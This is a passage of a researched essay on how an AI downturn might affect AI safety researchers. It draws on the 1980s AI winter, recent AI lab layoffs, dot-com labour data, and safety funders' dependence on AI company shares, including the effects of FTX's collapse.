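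At a later session of the Computer History Museum meeting, Lenat described how MCC shrank. It cut technical staff but kept its non-technical staff, so a ten-person purchasing department that had been reasonable for an organisation of 450 now served about 100 technical people. Overheads rose, which made government contracts harder to win. The most successful projects then left one by one, taking their sponsors with them, and Lenat accepted that this probably made MCC's troubles worse. In Phillips's account, which is less flattering to Cyc, several sponsors complained about the overheads, and after a long battle MCC decided to end the project in 1994.

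Lenat set up a company, Cycorp, with full rights to the technology. The team could have moved anywhere but liked Austin and stayed. Apple and Microsoft kept paying for a couple of years. From about 1996 to 2012 most of the money came from DARPA and the intelligence agencies, and after that from large companies. Lenat tried to take contracts in which at least half the work moved Cyc in the direction it was already going. In 2018 Cycorp had 65 employees, most of whom had been there for well over ten years, and only one left every year or two.

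Cyc received $40 million to $50 million over ten years, less than some histories suggest. Haigh credits Lenat with 400 researchers and more than $500 million from MCC, but by Lenat's own figures those were roughly the totals for the whole consortium. Cycorp also employed few people displaced by the AI bust. Most of its staff had doctorates in philosophy, because Lenat found philosophers cheaper to hire and easier to keep than computer scientists. His main partner on Cyc, Ramanathan Guha, left and was working at the web-browser company Netscape by 1999.

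Cycorp's researchers had secure jobs and kept working on the problem they cared about, but few people elsewhere built on their results. By 2017 Cyc contained 24.5 million rules and was still nowhere near general intelligence, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). By then, most of the field had turned to systems that learn from data.

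### How neural networks survived outside AI

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections between many simple units. An influential 1969 book had shown that the simplest neural networks could not recognise many kinds of pattern. In the 1980s most AI researchers worked with logic and hand-written rules, and the major AI textbooks ignored neural networks or dismissed them in a sentence or two. Neural-network researchers had therefore lost their standing in AI well before the expert-systems companies failed.

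According to Haigh, they found work in engineering schools, psychology departments and Bell Labs, the research laboratory of the telephone company AT&T. Many described their subject as pattern recognition or machine learning, and a separate conference for neural-network research began in 1987. The separation was still visible in 2011, when the chair of the main European AI conference invited machine-learning specialists to join its programme committee and few were interested.

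Much of the early support came from organisations with a practical problem to solve. In the mid-1980s Bell Labs began training networks to read handwritten digits, using examples from the US Postal Service, which wanted machines to read ZIP codes. By 1996 a manufacturer was putting the technology into commercial cheque-reading machines. Yann LeCun, a staff member, and Yoshua Bengio, a postdoc, worked on that system and later led university groups in New York and Montreal.

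Canadian funders were more patient. Geoffrey Hinton left Carnegie Mellon University for the University of Toronto, partly because he objected to American computer scientists working on the Reagan administration's missile defence programme. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which funds long-running groups of researchers at different universities, made him a fellow in 1987. In 2004 it began to support a small group of neural-network researchers under his leadership. Neural networks were still a marginal approach, and the funding let the group keep training students until computers were fast enough and datasets large enough for the approach to work well. In 2009 Hinton and two students spent a few months at Microsoft and matched a speech recognition system that a very large company had been developing for more than a decade. Three years later, the success of his group's image recognition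 system helped start the present boom.

Speech recognition was also partly sheltered from the winter, because IBM did not think of its speech research as AI. Its researchers trained statistical models on large amounts of text instead of trying to write down the rules of English. Not every specialist did well out of the new methods. Fred Jelinek, who ran IBM's group, joked that its systems improved every time he fired a linguist. Veterans of the speech teams at IBM and Carnegie Mellon produced Dragon NaturallySpeaking, which by the end of the 1990s could transcribe continuous speech on an ordinary personal computer. The bust did not drive them out of their old jobs, since James and Janet Baker had founded Dragon in 1982, before it began. But their case shows that a line of research could move from large laboratories to a small company and reach the public while AI was out of fashion.

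People tell these stories, such as who hired Hinton in 1987, because the research eventually succeeded. A philosopher writing in a 1996 textbook named artificial life, which simulated evolving organisms in software, as one of three main approaches to AI, but the field then faded. Case-based reasoning, which tackles a new problem by finding similar old ones, dominated the main American AI conference in 1990, according to Senator. Much less is known about the careers of people who worked on these subjects, and some may well have left research.

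The museum's meeting had the same bias, since most of the pioneers who spoke had founded companies or led projects. AI Corporation had been selling AI software since 1980 and raised $21.4 million from the stock market in 1990, but when the moderator asked about it, only one person knew much about its work. The moderator said, "Okay, they're gone", and moved on. The 60 people whom Teknowledge laid off would have been even harder to find.

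### Was there also a winter in the 1970s?

Many histories describe an earlier AI winter, which Senator dates from the mid-1970s to 1980. The usual account, which IEEE Spectrum repeats, is that governments cut funding because AI had failed to live up to its promises. In these histories, the turning point is often a 1973 report by James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, for Britain's Science Research Council. Lighthill opposed funding ambitious attempts at a general science of machine intelligence.

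Haigh rejects this account in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (2023). The AI group within the ACM, an American computing society, had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, after what were supposedly the worst years of the winter, it had 3,500. The ACM's total membership grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977, and the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in print. Haigh thinks any slowdown was worst at a few elite American laboratories that depended on military money. Researchers and graduates from those laboratories later gave the keynote talks and wrote the memoirs, so their experience came to be treated as the history of the whole field.

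Haigh presents the membership figures only as a first step. They are convincing evidence of interest in AI, but weaker evidence about jobs. Joining a society's special interest group is cheap, and some members were programmers in other fields who thought AI might be useful to them. Membership could have tripled while the laboratories with the most full-time researchers were cutting back.

Even at the elite laboratories, the researchers whose paths are known stayed in AI. In 1973 Congress barred the Pentagon's research agency from funding work without a direct military purpose. When the agency stopped funding a robot project at SRI, a Californian research institute, Peter Hart switched to expert systems. He later ran an AI laboratory for the oil-services company Schlumberger and in 1983 founded a start-up with another SRI veteran. Around 1979 Cordell Green left Stanford and persuaded the agency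 to move his group's funding to a private company, as his former student McCune recalled at the Computer History Museum. McCune and three colleagues soon left that company to start Advanced Decision Systems. These researchers were lucky that the expert-systems boom was about to begin, since those who lost grants in 1988 had to wait much longer for the next boom.

Britain probably suffered more. According to Haigh, Lighthill's report was meant to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important AI centre in the country. Phillips reports that the research council cut its AI funding afterwards and that British AI took ten years to recover. In 1983 the government began a new programme, Alvey, in response to Japan's investment in AI. It is unclear how many jobs disappeared at Edinburgh and elsewhere. Hinton, who had trained at Edinburgh, was teaching in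 Pittsburgh by the mid-1980s, but his case is weak evidence of what other researchers did.

Haigh doubts that Lighthill's attack on one laboratory caused cuts around the world, but the attack does show how vulnerable a group is when it depends on a single funder. American machine translation research had relied on military money and lost it in the same way, after a damning official report in 1966.

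### How far the comparison carries

In the 1980s universities employed a far larger share of AI researchers than they do now, and tenure probably kept many of them in the field. But only about a fifth of the technical safety posts in McAleese's count were in university groups, and students and postdocs, who don't have tenure, must hold many of those. Most safety researchers would therefore enter a downturn without tenure, as Gold Hill's programmers did.

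Safety researchers might also find it harder to continue their work under another name. Expert-systems engineers could sell the same skills under the name "business logic" because companies still wanted software that applied their rules. Some safety work has similar customers, since any business using AI wants to know whether it is reliable and secure. Research on whether future models might deceive their developers has few obvious buyers beyond the donors and laboratories that already pay for it.

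AI researchers in general have better prospects than they did in 1988. Senator puts investment in AI at around $1 billion in 1985. Corporate investment was more than $252 billion in 2024, and even a 90% fall would leave about 25 times the 1985 figure, before allowing for inflation. The expert-systems companies failed largely because their products disappointed customers. If a crash came while models were still improving, however, people who knew how to build them would have little reason to leave AI or hide what they did.

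The largest gap in the comparison is that expert-systems companies had no safety teams, so their histories cannot show whether an AI lab short of money would lay off its safety researchers before the people who build its products. Recent cuts at AI labs are better evidence.

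## Where do researchers go when an AI lab shrinks or closes?

Well-known researchers who leave a shrinking or failing AI lab usually go to another AI lab, often with an offer already in hand. Junior staff are much harder to track because newspapers rarely report where they go. Nearly all the recent cases come from years when other AI companies were hiring. After the dot-com crash of 2000, when most technology companies cut jobs at the same time, many workers left the industry, and newcomers were more likely to leave.

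### Meta's cuts in October 2025

On 22 October 2025, Meta laid off about 600 people in its AI division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Just under 3,000 people remained, according to Reporter.gr's *Meta*, so the company cut roughly one job in six. Those laid off worked on computing infrastructure, on products or at FAIR (Fundamental AI Research), Meta's longer-term research unit. Bloomberg's *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* (2025) reported that the cuts did not affect TBD Lab, a new group that included many of the highly paid researchers Meta had hired that summer.

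Meta was not short of money, having announced a $27 billion deal to finance a data centre in Louisiana the day before the layoffs. Alexandr Wang, who ran the division, told staff that in a smaller team "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was also frustrated with the company's progress after developers gave its Llama 4 model a muted reception, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Lays Off 600 Employees in AI Division* (2025). The newest and most expensive researchers kept their jobs while colleagues in older units lost theirs, though a company that needed to save money might choose differently.

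Nobody seems to have traced the 600 people Meta laid off. Meta kept some of them on the payroll until 21 November without giving them any work, and suggested they use the time to look for another role in the company. It also offered 16 weeks' severance pay, plus two weeks for each year of service, minus the notice period.

The FAIR researchers whose moves are public mostly left by choice. Some of Meta's AI staff had already gone to the French lab Mistral by the spring, according to Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025). Yann LeCun, who founded FAIR, left to start his own company. Soumith Chintala, the creator of PyTorch, a widely used neural-network tool that began at FAIR, joined the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. He became its chief technology officer in January 2026, according to Livemint's *Battle for AI talent heats up*. FAIR survived. According to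 People Matters' *Meta hired an AI safety team*, one founder of the safety start-up Virtue AI was due to report to FAIR's head, Rob Fergus, in June 2026, but Meta let the whole Virtue team go about four months later.

Chintala and LeCun could probably have found work anywhere in the industry, so their moves are poor evidence of what happened to junior research engineers.

### How large labs draw people from start-ups

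Thinking Machines lost several senior people within a year of its founding. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded it in February 2025 and brought about 20 OpenAI employees with her, according to Verdict's *AI startups are losing talent; Are defections the de facto?*. It raised about $2 billion that July. On 14 January 2026, OpenAI announced the return of two of the start-up's co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, and of Sam Schoenholz, a member of its founding team. OpenAI had been working on the hires for several weeks. Andrew Tulloch, another co-founder, had already gone to Meta, around the time Meta was cutting 600 people.

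Thinking Machines lost 13 of its original 42 staff within little more than a year, according to Realtid's *Hoppade av OpenAI för att starta rival*, a Swedish report that cites Business Insider. Meta hired seven people from the company. Thinking Machines was well funded and grew from just over 40 employees to more than 150 over the same period, but it could not outbid richer companies.

Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup*, give several reasons why young labs struggle to keep researchers. Larger companies can pay more in cash, and their shares are easier to sell. They also get new chips first because they buy so many. At Thinking Machines, Murati's startup, some staff were reportedly unsure what products the company meant to make. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with employees there thought money mattered most. Several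 people also left soon after completing a year at the company, when technology companies commonly release the first portion of an employee's shares.

A downturn would make the large companies' shares, and so their job offers, less valuable. But a start-up without much revenue would have more trouble raising its next round of funding, and its shares would look even riskier. Researchers would probably be even more likely to choose large labs, as long as those labs were still hiring.

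Researchers may also leave long before a company fails. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas left Google and founded the chatbot company Character.ai in 2021. Three years later Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license the company's technology and bring them back. Forristal reports in *The AI graveyard* that Character.ai carried on without them and filed for bankruptcy in 2026. By then Shazeer had moved again. Southern (2026) reports in *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* that he left Google for OpenAI in June, the same week that John Jumper, known for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left for Anthropic. Tracking only where Character.ai's staff went after the bankruptcy would miss both founders.

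Some broader evidence suggests that people prefer large employers when times are bad. In *Flight to Safety*, Bernstein, Townsend and Xu (2024) studied how people used AngelList Talent, a recruitment site for start-ups and other private companies, as the pandemic began. Their data covered 3.6 million job seekers and more than 185,000 openings, according to *The COVID-19 Pandemic and Labor Supply to Startups* (2021), NBER's summary of an earlier version of the paper. After the United States declared a national emergency on 13 March 2020, the average size of the companies people searched for rose by 25%. The same individuals became 20% more likely to look for companies with over 500 employees. They also lowered the minimum salary they would accept and began to consider part-time jobs and internships.

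Young companies lost applicants, especially experienced ones, which hurt their hiring. Meanwhile, large companies were advertising fewer jobs and small start-ups were advertising more. If AI researchers behaved the same way, the most experienced would compete for a shrinking number of jobs at the big labs. Junior researchers might find openings at young labs that senior researchers were avoiding, at least until those labs ran short of money too.

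### When a company closes or reorganises its lab

In September 2014 Microsoft closed its Silicon Valley research lab, which had 50 researchers, including 15 in a strong theory group, according to Computational Complexity's *Goodbye MSR-SVC* (2014). They heard the news one day and had to leave the building the next. Most were about to lose their jobs, though Microsoft planned to offer some of them positions elsewhere, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Last Day of Microsoft Research Silicon Valley*. Other theorists began arranging visiting university posts for them while they looked for permanent work, and Aaronson, in *Microsoft SVC*, expected MIT to play a small part. The researchers could get this help because theoretical computer science is a small field in which people know one another's papers. An engineer whose work had appeared only inside Microsoft's products could not have counted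 on such help.

The moves after Uber closed its AI lab are better documented, at least for the people who ran it. In May 2020, with the pandemic hurting its business, Uber announced about 6,700 job cuts and wound down AI Labs. Yuan (2020), in *Ex-Uber AI Chief Scientist Zoubin Ghahramani Joins Google Brain Leadership Team*, reports where three senior members went:

- Zoubin Ghahramani, Uber's chief scientist, joined the leadership of Google Brain in September and kept his professorship at Cambridge.
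- Kenneth Stanley joined OpenAI in June. There he led a team on open-endedness, the search for algorithms that never stop producing new and more complex results.
- Jeff Clune, a founding member of the lab, also left for OpenAI that year. He has since advised DeepMind, become a professor at the University of British Columbia and co-founded the start-up Recursive, as Clune lists on his website.

Uber's collapse in business did not spread to Google or OpenAI, and both had room for its leading researchers.

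On 22 July 2026, Amazon confirmed that it had cut jobs in the unit that builds its Nova models, but did not say how many. People who had worked on post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant, announced on LinkedIn that they had lost their jobs, according to Artvoice's *Amazon Cut Jobs In Its AGI Unit*. Amazon kept its chip engineers and still planned to spend $200 billion on infrastructure that year. Analysts thought it was giving up on building the best models and would concentrate on serving business customers, since it earns money from running AI whichever company has the best model. Vladimir Nesov had feared that cuts would come in this order, with researchers going long before data centres.

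Researchers can also keep their jobs but lose their group. In early September 2026 Microsoft moved AI Frontiers, a group of about 50 people that had researched software agents and new ways to train models, into its much larger product division, Microsoft AI. John Langford, who led the group, then left the company. Langford (2026), *The End of AI Frontiers*, describes the division's philosophy as scaling up models and "aggressively not research". Microsoft has not publicly answered him, and the group's web page states that it continues frontier research, according to Livemint's *Who is John Langford?*. Langford, who has led one of the main machine-learning conferences, can afford to resign over a disagreement about research, but a junior colleague who needs the salary may stay and work on whatever the new managers want.

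### What changed when the whole sector shrank

In all these cases, another employer was hiring. Even ordinary technology workers did reasonably well after the layoffs of recent years. Their average pay rose by 18.6% if they stayed in the industry and by 12% if they moved to another one, according to *Tech Brother, Where Art Thou?*, an analysis by Revelio Labs, which sells workforce data. The dot-com crash is a better guide to what happens when technology companies all cut jobs at once.

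*Crash and reboot* (Mann and Luo, 2010) uses official employment records to follow 11 high-tech industries, from software to aircraft manufacturing, through the crash and the recovery.

| Change in high-tech industries | Silicon Valley | Rest of the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs, 2000–04 | −25.8% | −13.0% |
| Jobs, 2004–08 | +7.9% | About the same |
| Jobs, 2000–08 | −19.9% | −6.2% |
| Average pay after inflation, 2000–04 | −15.8% | −1.2% |

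The pay figures include stock options, so part of the fall in Silicon Valley pay probably reflects options that lost their value. Two of the 11 industries, scientific research and pharmaceuticals, added about 2,700 jobs during the crash, helped by investment in biotechnology, but Silicon Valley's high-tech industries as a whole lost about 140,400.

Most of the job losses came late. By December 2000 the Nasdaq had fallen by more than half from its March peak, but unemployment in the heart of Silicon Valley was still only 2.4%. A year later it was 7%. About 60% of the jobs lost over four years were lost in 2002, after the national recession had ended. So it is too early to take comfort from the job market in December 2026, a month after the Nasdaq's worst day. Scale AI, which produces training data for AI labs, has just cut dozens of staff, according to Livemint's *Scale AI layoffs*. The roughly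 1,000 job cuts Amazon has just confirmed are in teams such as Kindle, books and human resources, according to IBTimes Australia's *Amazon Shares Dip Nearly 2% as AI Sell-Off Spreads to Big Tech*. If job losses lag share prices as they did after 2000, larger cuts in AI research could come in 2027 or 2028.

Employment totals don't show where people went, but payroll records give a partial picture. The Sphere Institute, a Californian think tank, followed the quarterly payroll records of nearly a million workers over nine years. In *Toll of Tech Bust in California Has Been Severe, Survey Shows*, Thurm (2004) reports that more than half of the people who worked for Californian technology companies in early 2000 had left the industry or the state by the end of 2003. Nearly a quarter had jobs outside technology. Another 28% no longer appeared on any Californian payroll, according to a Mercury News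 article that Matloff (2004) reproduced in *finally, a truthful report out of Silicon Valley*.

The data don't fully support the article's opening line that half of these workers "have left the field". A programmer would disappear from the Californian records after moving to a software company in Seattle, becoming self-employed or stopping work. Some people would also have changed industry in four years without a crash. But the quarter who took other jobs in California had definitely left technology companies, and many had to accept pay cuts of 10% to 30%.

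More skilled and better-paid workers were more likely to stay in the industry, where their wages kept rising through the bust. Nearly a third of the workers employed in early 2000 had not been working in California in 1995, and another quarter had been at companies outside technology. Both groups left technology or the state more often than those who had been in the industry all along.

AI safety probably has an even larger share of newcomers, since most jobs in the field are only a few years old. If safety researchers followed the Californian pattern, the field would lose many of the people it had just trained. Safety researchers may be more committed to staying than the average dot-com recruit was, because many chose the work out of concern about AI when other jobs paid better, but they would still need someone to pay them.

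Some of the Californians who left technology probably went to small local businesses. Bai, Li and Ma, in *Thy Bust, My Boom*, used US Census data to identify areas where a technology company with more than 50 employees had cut at least 30% of its staff in a single year between 2001 and 2004. Over the next three years, employment at other local businesses in those areas grew by 2.5% relative to similar businesses in areas without such layoffs. The growth was mainly at firms with fewer than 50 employees, and in trades such as retail, wholesale and construction. Among the smallest firms, those that hired highly skilled people from technology companies increased their revenue, while those that hired less skilled people did worse.

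So the skills were still useful, but in different work. A machine-learning engineer who joined a building supplier might greatly improve its stock control and never do AI research again.

The boom itself may do lasting damage to people who start their careers during it. Hombert and Matray (2019), in *The Long-Term Consequences of the Tech Bubble on Skilled Workers' Earnings*, followed skilled French workers who took their first jobs between 1998 and 2001. The share who started in information and communication technology rose from 17.5% to 31% during the boom, then fell to 19%. Those who joined the sector during the boom started on 5% more than similar workers in other sectors, but this advantage was gone by 2003, and by 2015 they earned 6% less.

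Losing a job in the bust explained almost none of this relative decline, most of which happened while people stayed in the same job. The decline affected engineers but not managers, and was larger at companies where more of the skilled staff were engineers. People who had entered the sector in the mid-1990s also ended up 6% behind, while those who entered after the crash caught up with their peers in other sectors. Hombert and Matray concluded that the engineers had learned skills that soon went out of date. In a later version of the study, *Innovation Booms, Easy Financing, and Human Capital Accumulation* (2026), they also found that investors had put a disproportionate share of their money into the companies whose workers later fell furthest behind.

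Junior AI researchers face a similar risk, because techniques for one generation of models may be of little use for the next. Senior researchers are less exposed if their reputations depend on choosing good problems. The French data, however, cover only private-sector employees, so they don't measure how many technology workers moved to universities or government, or how those workers fared.

### What stops researchers from moving

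Work visas put the tightest limit on some junior researchers. In the United States, a foreign worker on the common H-1B visa usually has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave. Meta's month of paid notice gave its staff about three months in total, but even that may not be enough when every lab has stopped hiring. In the Sphere Institute's study, one in four technology workers went without work for at least a full quarter at some point between 2000 and 2003. A famous researcher can usually find a sponsor quickly or may already have permanent residence, but a recent graduate may have to leave the country despite wanting to stay in the field.

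Non-compete agreements, which bar people from joining a rival for a time, matter less in California because courts there will not enforce them. Fallick, Fleischmann and Rebitzer (2005), in *Job Hopping in Silicon Valley*, found that college-educated men in Silicon Valley's computer industry changed employers more often than those in computer clusters outside California. Mobility was similarly high in other Californian computer clusters, which suggests that the law helps. But outside the computer industry, Californians moved no more than other Americans, so the law cannot be the whole explanation. Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, where courts can enforce a non-compete if its terms are reasonable. Employers can also sue former staff on other grounds, as Teknowledge did in the 1980s. The freedom to join a rival also helps researchers much less when the rival is cutting jobs too.

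Large labs pay more than universities, government and nonprofits, which discourages researchers from moving. A downturn would probably narrow the gap. In 2000 the average high-tech worker in Silicon Valley earned 88% more than one elsewhere in the country, and by 2004 the difference had fallen to 60%. Senior researchers who have already sold valuable shares could afford a lower salary, or none for a while. Junior researchers may have little saved and high rents, and could earn more as ordinary software engineers than in a temporary research post.

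None of the researchers named in these cases went straight into government. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute employ many safety researchers, but these jobs often require citizenship or a security clearance, which a displaced foreign researcher may lack.

Universities could take in some senior people, especially those with existing academic ties. Ghahramani still had his chair at Cambridge when Uber closed its lab, and Clune had been a professor before he went into industry. There are few permanent posts for everyone else. Departments usually appoint staff once a year, and each may have only one or two openings in AI. When a lab of 50 researchers closed in 2014, theorists had to improvise temporary places. Meta's cut involved twelve times as many jobs, and a downturn would bring several cuts of that size at once, probably while universities' industrial sponsors were also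 cutting spending. A junior researcher might find a postdoctoral post for a year or two, but a research engineer without a doctorate would rarely qualify for one.

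## Would there be money and jobs for safety researchers?

A moderate AI downturn would probably slow the growth of safety research without shrinking it. Before share prices fell in the autumn of 2026, donors expected to give the field about three times as much as in 2025, and the largest of them had more money than its staff could give away. A deep downturn would be more dangerous because much of the donors' wealth is in shares of AI companies, which also pay the safety researchers at the leading labs, so both sources of money could fail at the same time.

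### Who pays for safety research, and what they own

When Todd described this risk in 2024, he believed Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, still held old investments in Meta. Other safety donors had stakes in Anthropic. In early 2025, he estimated that more than half of philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures, and that many organisations got roughly 80% of their budgets from it.

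Good Ventures gives mainly through Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It is still the largest funder by far, but others are growing quickly. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, gives these figures for the main funders' spending on AI safety. The figures predate the sell-off, and many are best guesses.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Who is behind it |
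|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Wealthy donors it advises |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | Swiss nonprofit that also invests for profit |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Jaan Tallinn |
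| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |

Together the six would rise from $535 million to $1.75 billion, less some double counting. The Longview figure assumes that the second half of 2026 matches the first, which now looks optimistic.

The OpenAI Foundation is the funder most obviously exposed to a downturn. If OpenAI lost much of its value, the company might cut its own safety staff in the same year that the foundation cut its grants to outsiders. Coefficient's exposure is harder to judge. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, but he and Tuna moved their stake into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The stake would still lose value if Anthropic's share price fell.

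Anthropic's shareholders could soon matter more than all the funders in the table. The company has put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, and about half its staff take part in a scheme that matches the shares they pledge to charity by up to three to one. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the fund, the pledges and the matches were worth about $156 billion on 19 November, at roughly $95 a share. Four days later they were worth $144 billion. The seven founders have also promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price of $83. However, the prospectus describes those promises as revocable, and the founders have not decided who will get the money.

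Most of it will probably go to other causes, such as global health. But if safety research received 1% of the $144 billion each year, it would get $1.4 billion a year, more than Coefficient expects to give in 2026. If Anthropic's shares halved, 1% would be about $700 million, still more than the six funders gave in 2025.

If the shares fell to half the offer price, long-standing shareholders would be about as rich as they were in the spring. Investors paid $25.91 a share at the start of 2026 and $58.90 by early summer, according to the German site aktiencheck's *Anthropic Aktie*. The organisations in trouble would be those that had hired staff or signed leases based on the November price.

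Many donors could not protect themselves by selling. Staff other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their shares on the first day of trading, and can sell more in stages from 15 December. They can sell the largest block after the first-quarter results for 2027, or by 17 May at the latest, while the founders may have to wait a full year. *Most donors get risk wrong* points out that staff have some choice, such as whether to sell when the company lets them. It cites Hendrik Bessembinder's study of about 26,000 American shares since 1926, most of which returned less over their lifetimes than one-month Treasury bills.

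Anthropic's own safety teams are better placed than its donors, at least for a while. Anthropic (2026) announced that the company and its shareholders sold 1.127 billion shares at $83. The company keeps its part of the cash however far the share price falls.

### Mission hedging

Some donors hold AI shares as a mission hedge, an investment that gains value when the problem they care about becomes more urgent. The usual example is a climate foundation that buys shares in oil companies. If the world burns more oil, the shares rise and the foundation has more to spend on a worsening problem. If the world burns less, the foundation loses money but also needs it less. The economist Brigitte Roth Tran proved in 2019 that, under fairly weak assumptions, such a foundation should own more of these shares than a purely profit-seeking investor would. *A preliminary model of mission-correlated investing*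 notes that her proof doesn't establish how much more.

The hope in AI safety is that donors will have the most money if AI advances quickly and the least if it stalls. On this view, the crash Todd describes is partly a sign that this hedge is working.

One of Todd's readers thought owning AI shares gave donors a conflict of interest, because they would have a reason to oppose a pause in AI development, or at least to put off supporting one until the price recovered. Holding the shares in a charitable fund would stop donors from enriching themselves, but the reader thought people who hoped to give away a billion dollars would still be biased. Todd shared the worry but still thought selling would cost too much. If transformative AI arrived, AI companies might grow from about 5% of the stock market to more than half. A donor who held only a whole-market index fund would miss over 90% of the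 gains just when money mattered most.

The conflict also affects which groups receive the money. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* suggests that Anthropic's staff will tend to support evaluations and technical research, and are unlikely to give much to groups such as PauseAI that want to stop the company's work. METR refuses money from AI companies and their executives, and has turned down other donations to protect its impartiality. So one of the organisations best able to check Anthropic's claims would gain little from the company's success, and would depend on donors whose wealth comes from elsewhere.

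Another objection is that AI shares may be a poor hedge. *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn't Mission-Hedge AI Progress* reports that across American industries between 1973 and 2013, the correlation between an industry's revenue and its share returns was 0.21, where 1 means they move together perfectly. After subtracting the movement of the whole market, it was 0.04. An index of chip makers had a correlation of 0.17 with scores on AI tests, hardly better than the 0.15 for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The essay concludes that a simple basket of AI shares would reach a correlation of 0.3 at best, and that most donors would do better to borrow money and invest more in a diversified portfolio. Its data on AI end in 2021, when nobody could buy shares in Anthropic on the stock market, so the link may be somewhat closer now.

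There is reason to doubt this, since AI shares fell in 2026 while models kept improving. *Does EA's funding base have the wrong correlation structure?* had already suggested that AI shares may well collapse if AI goes badly, which is when donations matter most. For example, strict regulation after an accident could cause such a collapse. The post also gives the standard reply, that a fall in AI shares most likely means the technology has disappointed, but argues that the technical evidence points the other way. That seems right about the 2026 sell-off, given its causes.

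Another of Todd's readers favors the opposite hedge, in which donors own assets that rise when AI shares fall. This reader argues that if researchers have little hope of making AI safe on a short schedule, money is worth most when a crash has given them extra years. Few large donors seem to have invested this way. The choice depends on whether money does more good when AI is advancing quickly or during a downturn, and donors who disagree about that could reasonably hold opposite portfolios. A mix of the two would be safer for the researchers they support.

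### How a fall in share prices would reach researchers

Suppose a donor has $10 billion, half in AI shares and half in other assets, and gives away $500 million a year. In a crash, the AI shares fall by 50%, to $2.5 billion, and the other assets fall by 20%, to $4 billion. The donor now has $6.5 billion, a loss of 35%. The size of future grants depends on the donor's spending rule.

| | Before the crash | After, giving 5% of assets | After, giving a fixed $500 million |
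|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | $10 billion | $6.5 billion | $6.5 billion |
| Annual grants | $500 million | $325 million | $500 million |
| Grants as a share of assets | 5% | 5% | 7.7% |

A donor who gives 5% of current assets passes the whole loss on to grantees at once. Giving 5% of average assets over the past three years would spread the loss out, with grants of about $442 million, $383 million and then $325 million if prices stayed low. The fixed budget protects grantees completely but gradually uses up the remaining assets, which would last a little over 21 years if they earned 5% a year.

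A donor who expects transformative AI within a decade gives up little by running out of money in the 2040s. Safety donors therefore have more reason than most foundations to keep their budgets steady through a crash. They might still cut spending, particularly if they feared that prices would fall further.

Coefficient may also have some slack. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post by one of its staff from the spring of 2026, estimates that a new grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in the first year. Without that hire, the money usually sits unspent for another year. If Coefficient has such a backlog, a fall in its donors' wealth would shrink the backlog before it forced any cuts. Even a 35% cut to its planned $1 billion would leave $650 million, well above the $400 million of 2025.

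The Coefficient writer was recruiting, and so had reason to stress a shortage of staff. One reader was unconvinced and named five organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that he thought could each use another $10 million well. The Coefficient writer replied that some groups were waiting for someone to review their requests. Others wanted more donors so that they would depend less on Coefficient, but money from elsewhere was harder to find. A downturn that hurt the smaller funders most would increase that dependence.

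Existing grants would delay the effect on jobs. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* says its AI governance grants typically last one or two years and pay $200,000 to $2 million a year. A group that won a two-year grant in the summer of 2026 could pay its staff until mid-2028, while a group due for renewal this winter might learn within weeks how the sell-off had affected its donors.

### What happened after FTX collapsed

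The safety field has already lost a large donor suddenly. In February 2022, the crypto exchange FTX's charitable foundation launched the Future Fund, which gave about $32 million to AI safety projects by August. Open Philanthropy gave about $73 million that year, and the next two funds gave about $12 million combined. FTX thus supplied more than a quarter of the money from the main funds that year. Its grants included $5 million to Ought, a nonprofit building an AI research assistant, and $1.5 million for alignment theory at Cornell University.

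FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022 and the Future Fund closed. Many groups that had received money after 11 August had to return it. FTX had also invested $500 million in Anthropic. The bankruptcy administrators sold that stake for $884 million in 2024 to repay customers, according to Fortune (2025). Anthropic kept the original investment, but the profits could no longer pay for safety research. Based on the price investors were paying for Anthropic in early 2024, the stake equalled nearly 300 million of today's shares, which would be worth about $24 billion at the November 2026 offer price.

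Other donors filled part of the gap. In the month of the bankruptcy, Open Philanthropy gave $5.16 million to the Center for AI Safety and $1.25 million to the Alignment Research Center. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave safety groups about $13 million in its first round of 2023, compared with $7 million in all of 2022. The donors might have made some of these grants even without the bankruptcy.

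It is harder to tell which research projects ended, because a project that never gets its promised grant leaves little trace. Some people had left their jobs to start safety organisations while money was plentiful. A few months later, funding had fallen back to near its earlier level and many more people were competing for it. One forum member guessed that perhaps hundreds of people had made costly decisions they would not have made without FTX.

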